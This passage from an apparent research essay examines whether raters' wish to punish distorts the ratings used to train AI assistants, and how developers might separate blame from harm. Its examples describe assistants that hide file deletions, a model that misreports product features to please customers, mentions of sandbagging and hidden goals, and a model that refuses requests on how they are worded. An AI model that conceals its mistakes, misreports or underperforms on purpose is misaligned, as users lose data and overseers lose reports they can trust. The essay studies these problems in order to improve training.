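Even the combined weight on blame can be hard to estimate, because blameworthy outputs often do more harm. Suppose that in every pair one answer is both more harmful and more blameworthy, by one unit each. Raters who give harm a weight of 2 and blame a weight of 0 will choose the better answer 88% of the time, and so will raters who give each a weight of 1. To estimate the two weights separately, researchers need data with some harmful answers that nobody would blame and some blameworthy answers that did no harm.

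The transplant scenarios in *Moral Change or Noise?* list how many years of life each patient would gain, along with past serious crimes and daily alcoholic drinks, which some people might treat as reasons a patient deserves the transplant less. In one scenario, the patient who would gain 15 years has committed two serious crimes, while the patient who would gain 10 has committed none. A vote for the second patient could be retributive, or it could reflect that patient's longer wait, which is seven years instead of one. Using many scenarios with different combinations of features can separate the weight a person gives to crimes from the weight given to waiting time, but it can't show whether a person who counts drinking against a patient is thinking about what the patient deserves or about how long the new organ will last.

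Similar vote shares can also come from different mixtures of raters. In the earlier example with answers A and B, one rater in five had a retributive weight of 1.5, the others had none, and A received 62% of the votes. A would also receive 62% if every rater had a weight of about 0.32. Votes pooled without rater identities can't separate these cases, but votes linked to individual raters can if each person judged many similar pairs. In the first case, raters with no retributive weight choose A about 69% of the time and the others about 33%, while in the second everyone chooses A about 62% of the time.

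Lambert and colleagues mention that some behavioural economists think a "preference" may be a convenient summary of psychological dispositions, perceived norms and ethical duties more than a statement of what someone values. On that view, it is unsurprising that a score trained to reproduce choices doesn't separate the motives behind them.

Existing data can still help answer narrower questions. Researchers could label each answer for admitted breaches and actual harm, and estimate the weight on each much as Revel and colleagues did for eloquence and refusal. A heavy penalty for admitting breaches that did no harm would need explaining, and researchers could use those transcripts in an experiment. Without such a penalty, retribution could hardly be having much effect on that part of the data, unless credit for honesty cancelled it out.

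Some developers may also have ratings that they collected only to evaluate a finished model. If the raters knew this, a developer could compare those ratings with training ratings to see whether people score differently when their scores won't train the model. The comparison would be weak, because the tasks and raters probably differ, and an evaluation can still affect what the developer builds next. Metz and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person, the interface and the learning system. That state includes what the rater believed her score would do, so a dataset would need to record this belief. To separate retribution from concern about consequences, though, the developer would have to vary the use of ratings at random. For example, it could tell raters before a random 5% of tasks that it will delete their scores, and then delete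 them.

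## Collecting and using ratings so that penalties follow consequences

A developer that finds retribution in its ratings can change the questions raters answer, the information they see, or the way training uses their answers. Asking raters to consider consequences will probably not remove the retribution, because people often misjudge why they punish. Researchers developed the methods below mainly for other purposes, such as preventing deception and needless refusals, and nobody appears to have tested whether they reduce retribution.

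### Asking for facts and verdicts separately

A single score for the archive transcript combines what happened with what the rater thinks of it. A developer could instead ask the rater whether the assistant deleted files that the user wanted left alone, whether the user permanently lost anything, and whether the assistant reported the deletion. The rater would give her overall verdict in a separate field. The developer could then decide how many points to deduct for each fact, and any wish to punish the assistant would mostly affect the verdict.

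*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) gives a related reason for separating criticisms. A child who hears only "wrong" can't tell whether she misunderstood the idea, made a slip or should have kept her doubts to herself, and may start to hide her doubts. The paper hypothesizes that AI systems could learn to hide doubts in the same way.

However, verdicts are harsher when they are worked out from facts than when people judge directly. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional rules, covering office clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers, who did not see the rule, noted which features an image or text had, and the researchers counted any prohibited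 feature as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled each item.

The two procedures should logically give the same result, but the verdicts based on facts contained more violations under all four rules. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who knew the rule were also less likely to report the feature. Telling the fact-finders about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

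Models trained on the fact-based verdicts were harsher too, and wrongly found more violations. On average, training on these verdicts reduced accuracy as much as adding 20% to 40% noise to the labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who give a verdict allow the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation could hurt someone. If a rater thinks that a false accusation is c times as bad as a missed violation, she should find a violation only when its probability is above

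c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and with c = 3 it is 75%. A dog that she considers 60% likely to count as "large" breaks the rule at the 50% threshold but not at the 75% threshold.

A developer that asked raters for facts instead of verdicts, then applied a fixed deduction, might therefore penalise more answers than the raters would have. It could at least see the deduction and reduce it, which it can't do with the effect of a rater's hidden motive on a score. It is also unclear whether raters would give an AI system the benefit of the doubt, since a false accusation does the system no obvious harm.

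Even with separate questions, blame may still affect the facts that raters report. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their view of ambiguous evidence to support the verdict they were forming. A rater who is angry about the deletion might be quicker to report that a restored file looks damaged. In the researchers' own tasks, the order in which people gave the facts and the verdict made no significant difference, but judging a photograph of a dog is much simpler than judging a long transcript. Developers could have some people record the facts and others give the verdicts, or take the facts from a log of the assistant's commands.

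### Showing raters what happened next

Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so they have to predict how useful it will be. An assistant can raise its score by making that prediction more optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to simulate what the user would do after reading the answer and what would happen as a result, then showing this to the evaluator before they give a rating. Because the simulated outcome does not depend on the assistant's claims about it, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate.

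They tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products. The simulated customer wanted a particular feature and had to ask about it. Buying a product without that feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings, so the training used no human ratings.

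When the researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on immediate ratings, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the customer's actual benefit fell to −0.71. In one example, a model trained this way claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome produced lower satisfaction (0.41) but a positive benefit (0.18).

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Before learning whether their purchase met the requirement, the two groups were about equally satisfied (3.74 out of 5 for immediate ratings and 3.69 for hindsight). Afterwards, 64% of the immediate-ratings group regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the hindsight group.

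In the archive case, a simulation could show the rater that, months after the assistant hides a deletion, the user looks for a contract and it is gone. Even a retributive rater could then blame the dishonest answer for that loss, and would probably prefer the transcript in which the assistant restored the files and reported the deletion.

However, hindsight shows raters the effects of the output but not the effects of the penalty, which retributive raters ignore. A rater can see that the user lost nothing and still think the assistant deserves a low mark. The developer would also have to show raters what the mark will do, for example that earlier penalties have made the model stop reporting deletions. Even that might not be enough, since previews of this kind did little to help people train virtual dogs.

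Simulated outcomes can also introduce outcome bias. Suppose one answer checks the backup before deleting anything, while another skips the check, which saves the user a minute but destroys the archive 5% of the time. If each rater sees one simulated outcome per answer and votes for the better one, the hasty answer wins 95% of the votes. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will score it about 2.9 points higher. This happens however valuable the archive is, because each vote records only which outcome was better, and collecting more votes won't help. The developer could show each rater a large sample of outcomes for each answer, including some in which the archive is lost, or ask for numerical estimates of harm and average them. Liang and colleagues' shopping task largely avoided this problem, because whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on chance.

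A simulation can stop too early as well. Liang and colleagues show that when it covers N steps, leaving out the later ones changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward per step. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation could therefore miss the loss of a backup that nobody needs until next year.

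### Judging the answer instead of the request

Raters may also disapprove of the user. A rater who reads a request that sounds criminal might mark down any helpful answer, even a harmless one, because they think the user does not deserve help.

OpenAI's older safety training had a similar weakness, although retribution was not the cause. It taught models to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious one, even though the answer would have been equally dangerous either way.

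Their alternative scores the answer with

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0 and earn nothing. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. An answer can also count as helpful if it explains a refusal well or suggests a safe alternative.

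Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method. Without seeing OpenAI's safety policy, human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real requests related to illicit behaviour. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe and 87% of those from the model trained on refusals, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. In automated grading, it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor.

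The same formula could score an assistant that handles files, but the developer would have to grade the breach by severity. Suppose the transcript with the restored archive has h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, and one that leaves the files deleted has h = 0.9 and s = 0.3. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.27, so the assistant has a reason to repair the damage. If the grader set s = 0 for every broken instruction, both would score 0 and the repair would not raise the score.

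OpenAI's policy still considers the user's intentions in one case. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow. This can be a sensible precaution, because a person who announces a plan to blow up a building is more likely to misuse the answer. The rule could also reflect a feeling that such a person deserves no help. To distinguish the two motives, one could ask OpenAI whether it would keep the rule for information that the user could find just as easily elsewhere.

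### Rewarding admissions separately

A rater who penalises an assistant for a deletion it admitted may teach it to stop admitting deletions. OpenAI's confession method prevents this for one kind of report by scoring that report separately and only for honesty.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed would be higher. Most of the failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake.

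Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty can pay even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose that an accepted confession earns 1 point, a false one passes with probability q, and an honest one passes with probability p. Honesty pays whenever p is greater than q, which is likely because a model that broke a rule can point to the evidence. Now suppose that the developer also takes off m points for whatever the model admits. Honesty then pays only if

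p − m > q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, a retributive penalty of half a point on admissions is enough to make lying more rewarding. Separate scoring avoids this by keeping m at zero.

The letter with false word counts comes from a test whose grader was bad at counting, so the false counts fooled it. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

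Barak and colleagues report that training made the model more likely to link its bad behaviour to a specific failed objective, but results seemed to get worse on a test in which a model might deliberately perform badly to avoid failing a deployment rule. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. They also note that a model may be honest about everything in the report and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

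The model writes its confession in a separate report, and only when a system message requests one. What it tells the user is still part of the main answer, so a punitive rater could teach the model to hide a deletion from the user while admitting it in the confession. For the user to learn of the deletion, the developer would have to pass on the confession or also reward honesty in the main answer.

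The developer can still penalise the breach using other evidence, such as the command checks Li and Shi used in RLVP. This addresses an objection a retributive rater might raise, that the model keeps whatever reward it gained by breaking the rule. But if the developer penalised the model based on its confessions, the model would again have an incentive to lie.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that confession training might make a model worse at its ordinary work because it changes the parameters used for that work. It proposes putting honest reporting in an add-on that is inactive while the main model answers. The paper also describes earlier research in which training models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions made them more likely to admit hidden goals in adversarial tests. Penalising models for admitting small mistakes might make them less likely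 to admit hidden goals, though that does not follow from this result.

### Rules, rubrics and AI graders

A written rubric makes the weight on blame visible. In the rating model, a rater values an answer at −h − ρb, and nobody can work out ρ, the weight on blame, from a single score. A rubric that takes off 1.5 points for any admitted breach sets ρ at 1.5 for everyone who follows it, and the developer can change that number without hiring raters again. But the rubric trains the assistant exactly as raters whose own ρ was 1.5 would. It removes differences between raters and replaces their motives with those of whoever wrote it.

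Many rubrics turn a list of facts into a score, so they can also produce the harshness that Balagopalan and colleagues found. A more careful rubric would separate the breach from the repair and give credit for reporting the breach. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which Yuan and colleagues mention as earlier work, similarly break a safety policy into clauses to give more detailed feedback.

AI graders do not get tired or irritated over a long shift, but they learned from text written by people who do. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, models punished more often than people did, and three of the four models also reported a greater improvement in mood after punishing. These reports may not describe real feelings, and none of the models is newer than early 2025, but the results do not suggest that replacing people with an AI grader removes punitive judgments.

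In *Sparks of Rationality*, steering a Qwen3 model towards anger made it recommend harsher punishments in legal cases, as anger does in people. In human studies, this effect was weaker when people expected to have to justify their decisions. Developers could ask a model grader to justify its score with evidence from the transcript, but it is unclear whether that would also weaken the effect in a model.

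AI graders may not copy every human bias to the same degree. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that irrelevant good qualities, such as high social status, influenced language models less than they influenced people. However, the models tended more than people to see victims as morally good. A grader with that tendency might penalise the assistant more when the transcript makes the user sound like a victim, even if the loss is the same.

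Some errors by AI graders look retributive but have a different cause. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge checked a database migration and confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but still failed the run after receiving a false warning attributed to an expert. Without the warning, the same judge scored the run 0.99. The judge penalized the run despite its correct outcome because it gave too much weight to the warning, so the remedy would be to make the judge less deferential.

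A developer can test an AI grader more easily than a human one. The developer can submit the same transcript a thousand times, changing only whether the grader is told that its score will affect training, and no habit carries over from one attempt to the next. But the grader may be imitating how people respond to being told this, so the test would show how it scores but not why it scores that way.

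Another option is to correct a grader after training, as Fein and colleagues did for reward models that penalised doubt. The corrected models still preferred the direct answer on questions where they had already ranked the answers correctly, but preferred the hedged answer where they had ranked them wrongly. A similar correction for blame should reduce the penalty where blame misleads the reward model and keep it where blame indicates real harm.

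### The case for keeping raters' moral judgments

All these methods give more influence to the developer's measures of harm and less to the rater's sense of wrongdoing. Some of what the rater contributes may be worth keeping.

Suppose the assistant reads the user's diary while tidying the folder, uses nothing from it and never mentions it. The user loses no files or time, so a simulation of outcomes would probably show no harm. Many raters would still penalise the assistant, and their indignation would be evidence of a norm that the simulation had missed. Balagopalan and colleagues similarly argue that people judge violations as a whole and that their judgment does not divide neatly into facts and a rule.

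But a rater can recognise that reading the diary was wrong without wanting retribution. She may give the low mark because she wants assistants to respect privacy. The developer needs raters to judge whether the act was wrong, which they can do with or without a retributive motive. It could record these verdicts separately and look for answers that raters condemn but that score as harmless on its own measures. If the raters have noticed a real harm, the developer should add it to those measures.

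A fixed rule can also be safer than a forecast for each case. In the example of the hasty answer, a retributive rater who thought it reckless to skip the check would always vote against that answer, and so would train a safer assistant than colleagues who voted for whichever simulated outcome was better. Forecasts also allow wishful thinking, because a rater can persuade herself that a particular deletion was an exception.

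This argument supports rules more than retribution. Someone who cares about consequences can adopt a rule against skipping the check, since people are bad at forecasting rare disasters. If the rule starts to do damage, for example by teaching the assistant to hide deletions, she can change it. A retributive rater would have less reason to change it. She may also apply it inconsistently, because an apology or a flippant tone can change how blameworthy a breach seems.

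Removing moral judgments from ratings also shifts power to developers. The company would decide what counts as harm, write the simulation and choose how many points to deduct for each fact. Suppose a shopping assistant pressures lonely customers into buying subscriptions they later say they enjoy. Raters might condemn this, but a company that measured satisfaction could dismiss the raters' low marks as punitive. Filtering out spiteful feedback carries the same risk, because whoever runs the filter decides which objections count as spiteful.

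Raters are an imperfect check on that power, because companies choose them, instruct them and can ignore them. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that their participants, all from one online platform, may not represent other groups. They expect judgments to vary between cultures and over time, and argue that public oversight should consider who takes part. They also recommend that developers disclose the questions they asked when collecting labels. A developer that weighted facts and verdicts separately could publish the weights too, so that outsiders could see how much influence each had. The developer could also have people judge finished models without showing them its policy, as OpenAI did with its safety training.

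### Whether penalties need to be unconditional

Retributive anger may have evolved because someone who is certain to retaliate deters offenders better than someone who weighs the costs after each offence.

Raters, by contrast, lose almost nothing by giving a low mark, and its main effect on the model comes afterwards. A rater who cares about consequences therefore has a reason to penalise every breach as long as doing so improves the model, and she does not need anger to follow through.

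Training also does not require the model to anticipate the penalty, so an occasional penalty can work as well as a certain one. If raters take off two points for a random half of deletions, a reward model that predicts the average score will learn a one-point penalty, just as it would if they took off one point every time.

Exceptions to a penalty matter when the model can bring them about. If raters forgive deletions that come with an apology, the model can learn to delete files and apologise. A developer can prevent this by not letting apologies reduce the penalty, which makes the penalty unconditional in that respect. The developer can still drop the penalty when it stops being useful, as Li and Shi did once their agent reliably followed the rules.

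Commitment could matter more for a model that understands its training and can predict its raters. Suppose such a model hides its deletions whenever raters penalise admitted ones. Raters who care about consequences might then stop penalising admissions, and the model could carry on deleting files. Retributive raters would keep penalising the deletions they knew about, but the model could avoid those penalties by continuing to hide its deletions. If the developer could detect deletions without the model's help, for example from the command log, hiding them would no longer work, and raters who care about consequences would have no reason to stop penalising admitted deletions.
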